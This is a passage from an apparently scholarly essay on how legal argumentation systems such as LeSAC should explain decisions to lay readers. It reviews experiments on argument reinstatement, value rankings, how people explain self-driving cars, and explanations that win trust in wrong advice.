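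So at least nine people would recommend the tool even though they did not say it had told them what they needed to understand their situation. It was evidently easier to satisfy people than to help them understand, and even the lower figures are people's own impressions, which nobody checked against the law. The respondents were also volunteers, fewer than one for every 500 uses of the tool.

Over 60 days, 52% of both tenants and landlords chose "Other" when the tool asked about their problem, either because the tool did not cover it or because they did not recognise the right category. The tool contained 127 conditions at the time. Someone has to find the relevant norms before an explanation can list them, and lay users may need the most help with that step.

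JusticeBot has one advantage over LeSAC for these users. It gives them examples of what "the landlord suffers serious prejudice" has meant, while LeSAC would rely on the phrase as an accepted fact. The drawback is that users who misjudge their own situation may receive the wrong information at the end.

### Does it help to mention the objection?

A fuller list for Roger would mention that passengers may normally drink, and then explain why this does not help him. Readers would have to follow a claim, an objection and a reply. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested this pattern on 20 people in Dubai, using six everyday topics. One sequence went roughly like this:

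- Claim: the battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- Objection: someone changed the battery today, so it is working.
- Reply: the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

Participants rated their confidence in the claim's conclusion on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.9 for the claim alone, 4.0 after the objection and 5.2 after the reply. Under Dung's theory, the claim is accepted both on its own and after the reply. Participants' confidence moved in the direction the theory predicts, but the reply did not fully restore it.

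In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the experiment with more people. In 103 complete responses, average confidence was 5.61 for the claim alone and 5.21 after the reply. A second group saw all three arguments at once and averaged 5.12, not significantly different from 5.21. A third group first read the general rules, such as that a car halts if its battery is not working. This group was more confident throughout, but the reply still did not restore confidence to its original level. Stating the norms before the facts might therefore make an explanation more convincing. The experiment did not measure whether reading the rules first also made the arguments clearer.

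Rahwan and colleagues conclude that software that argues with people may do better not to reveal an objection, even one it can answer. A manufacturer that wanted passengers to accept the duty to stay sober could take this as a reason to leave out n6.

That would be a mistake with most passengers, who already know that passengers may drink. Roger starts in the same position as participants who had heard the objection, so the relevant comparison for him is between 4.0 and 5.2, and the reply helps. Rahwan and colleagues recommend that software have a reply ready when a user raises an objection. Mentioning the objection may well reduce the confidence of a reader who has never thought of it, but that reader also learns something true about the law. Becoming less certain after hearing about a rival norm does not mean that the reader understands the decision any less.

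It is not clear why confidence fails to recover. Rahwan and colleagues suggested that one objection prompts people to think of others. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues expected this effect to weaken if people saw everything at once, but it did not. They point out that participants may also have read the examples differently from the researchers. If changing the battery is evidence that it didn't fail, and its failure is evidence that it wasn't changed, then the claim and the objection attack each other, and some loss of confidence is reasonable. The examples were mostly about facts, although Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues added one about whether to ban animal testing. In Roger's case, the objection is a valid norm that loses because of a ranking, and the experiments contained no rankings.

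A second study by Rahwan and colleagues, with 47 people, tested two replies that contradicted each other. The claim was that Cody does not fly and so cannot escape by flying, and the objection was that Cody is a bird. One reply said that Cody is a rabbit, and the other that Cody is a cat. Together they restored confidence in the claim as well as a single reply did. This matters for the choice between extensions, because the grounded extension accepts neither reply and so leaves the claim open. A cautious system could therefore tell people that a question is undecided when they regard it as answered. But people's intuitions may depend on the example. The philosopher John Horty reported that most people he had shown a case of this kind were suspicious of the conclusion.

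Graphs may help people notice how arguments are connected. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic found that participants followed certain principles of argumentation theory more often when they saw a graph of the arguments. Participants also judged two sets of arguments with the same pattern of attacks differently, presumably because the topics influenced their judgment. The graph reduced this difference. These findings support using displays like AF-XRAY for readers who need to see which argument depends on which. Cerutti (2019) considers text a real alternative to graphs, and describes tests of whether formal argumentation matches human argument as "far from conclusive."

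### When readers have their own ranking

*Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, by Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, reports the most relevant experiment on rankings. The experiment compared people's judgements of arguments in plain English with the results of a formal system by Prakken and Sartor. The two agreed in most cases. The exceptions seem to have come from what participants already knew about the topic.

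This gives some reason to think that people can follow a ranking if the text states it. But the writer of an explanation cannot control what else people know. A passenger who believes the car drives itself perfectly well may doubt that anyone on board needs to be able to control it, and nothing in the sobriety list addresses that doubt.

People may also understand a ranking but reject it. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports four experiments on a type of system that Bench-Capon developed. In these systems, each argument promotes one value, and one argument's attack on another fails if the other's value ranks higher. LeSAC uses principles in a similar way.

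In the first experiment, 64 Argentine students read about Martina, a diabetic who has lost her insulin and is about to fall into a coma. She considers entering the empty house of Carla, an acquaintance, to use Carla's. The students assessed four arguments:

- Martina may do this, because her life depends on it.
- She may not, because it infringes on Carla's property.
- She may do it if she replaces the insulin afterwards.
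- She may do it and need not replace the insulin, because she could take it to save her life even if she were too poor to compensate Carla.

The students chose the value behind each argument, compared the importance of life and property, and said which arguments were incompatible, which defeated which, and which won. Across the experiments, people accepted arguments based on how important they considered the values, largely regardless of which arguments they thought attacked or defeated others. They tended not to accept an argument that promoted a value they did not share, even if it would have won under every possible ranking of the values. Their view of the values also changed depending on the conclusion they were inclined to reach.

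In LeSAC, then, showing p6 < p5 will inform readers but may not persuade them. A licence holder who strongly wants to keep lending may decide that honouring licences matters more than enforcing bans. The explanation would still have succeeded if that person could say, "The law puts the ban first, and I think it is wrong." It would help to state where the ranking comes from, since appeals against a ranking in a statute and complaints about a designer's choice go to different bodies.

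Participants also often saw more than one value behind an argument. The third argument about Martina naturally involves both life and property. Similarly, a rule that drivers must be sober protects other road users as well as ensuring control of the car. A list with one principle per norm can therefore seem incomplete to a reader even when it correctly reports what the system used.

A system also cannot assume that readers are consistent. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks* cites work by Rosenfeld and Kraus in which a significant share of people accepted conflicting arguments, partly, the researchers thought, to appear impartial. Roger might likewise agree that he has to stay sober and that passengers may drink, without noticing that the two norms conflict in his case. An explanation that leaves out the permission gives him no prompt to notice the conflict.

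### How people explain self-driving cars

Yu and Lu's explanations are about cars, so the reasons people give for a self-driving car's actions are relevant. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short driving scenarios, 14 in all, and asked them to explain what a particular vehicle did. Another 382 people rated these explanations for quality, trustworthiness and complexity.

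Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish four kinds of explanation, which correspond unevenly to LeSAC's material. For Roger's duty they would look like this:

| Kind | Example | Nearest part of LeSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He must be sober so that he can control the car and watch the road. | Principle p5 |
| Cause | He must be sober because he is the only passenger. | Norms n4 and n5, with a fact that the list omits |
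| Counterfactual | If there were another passenger, he could drink. | None, without running the system again |
| Description | He must be sober because he may not be drunk. | The strict step in the defending argument |

The last kind only restates what it is supposed to explain, which is another reason to replace the strict step with the losing norm.

The raters considered explanations by purpose significantly better than counterfactual ones. The best predictor of how good and how trustworthy they found an explanation was how strongly it seemed to refer to a purpose. This is encouraging for LeSAC, because its list includes principles, which give purposes and which a bare trace of the rules would leave out. Gyevnar and colleagues explicitly count the purpose of traffic laws among such purposes.

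The purpose of a manoeuvre can differ from the principle behind a norm. A bystander asked why the car left its lane would probably say that it swerved to avoid hurting the dog. In LeSAC, this purpose appears as a duty in the norms n3 and n5. The principle behind them, p2, is that an animal's life counts for more than property, which seems to better explain why the car swerved even if doing so would damage it. A readable explanation would need both, starting with the purpose of avoiding harm to the dog.

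People were also as likely to mention mental states when explaining a self-driving car's behavior as when explaining a human driver's. This makes purposes easy to grasp, but it can lead people to assign responsibility to the wrong party. Someone might say the car wanted to spare the street lamp, although the preference was the manufacturer's. The list omits that preference, so readers have no way to correct the impression.

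The ratings measure what people like, and other studies suggest that this can differ from what helps them predict what a system will do. Gyevnar and colleagues describe an experiment by Celar and Byrne in which an algorithm judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some participants read that five units had put the person over the limit, and others read that the person would have been under it after three. Participants found the second kind of explanation, a counterfactual, more satisfying. Counterfactuals have also done more to help users predict what such systems will decide.

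The complexity of the task may explain the difference. An alcohol limit is a simple rule, whereas driving involves several vehicles that respond to one another. Yu and Lu's two cases also differ in complexity. Roger's duty to stay sober depends on a few conditions, so a sentence about a second passenger might teach him more than the principle does. The swerve into the tree involves a chain of seven norms, so a statement of purpose may be a better place to start. Only a test that asked readers to predict new cases could establish this.

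### Convincing explanations of wrong decisions

In the Dutch experiments, explanations made people more willing to follow advice, which is desirable only if the advice is right. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) studied whether explanations lead to *appropriate trust*, meaning that people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. The participants were retired police officers and lay people, who were given a system that predicted crime. Explanations that combined text and visuals increased the officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. None of the forms of explanation tested produced appropriate trust in either group.

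Explanations don't always increase trust, either. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested another mock crime-prediction system with serving Dutch police officers and found that explanations had no effect on their trust. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement. Selten and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues, which found that explanations can persuade users to follow incorrect advice.

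These systems did not list norms and principles, so the results apply only partly to LeSAC. An officer can hardly check the statistics behind a crime prediction, whereas a reader can look up or dispute a norm. But a list of norms can also be persuasive because it resembles the law.

For example, a system that contained the county's mistaken rule about guide dogs in harness could cite it to the restaurant owner and add that the rule protects customers' health. If owners behave like the police officers in Selten and colleagues' study, an owner who preferred to keep dogs out would find this especially convincing. The owner could pass a comprehension test by correctly predicting what the system would decide about a guide dog without a harness, but would still break federal law by turning the woman away. A reference to the legal text behind the rule would at least give the owner a way to discover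 the mistake.
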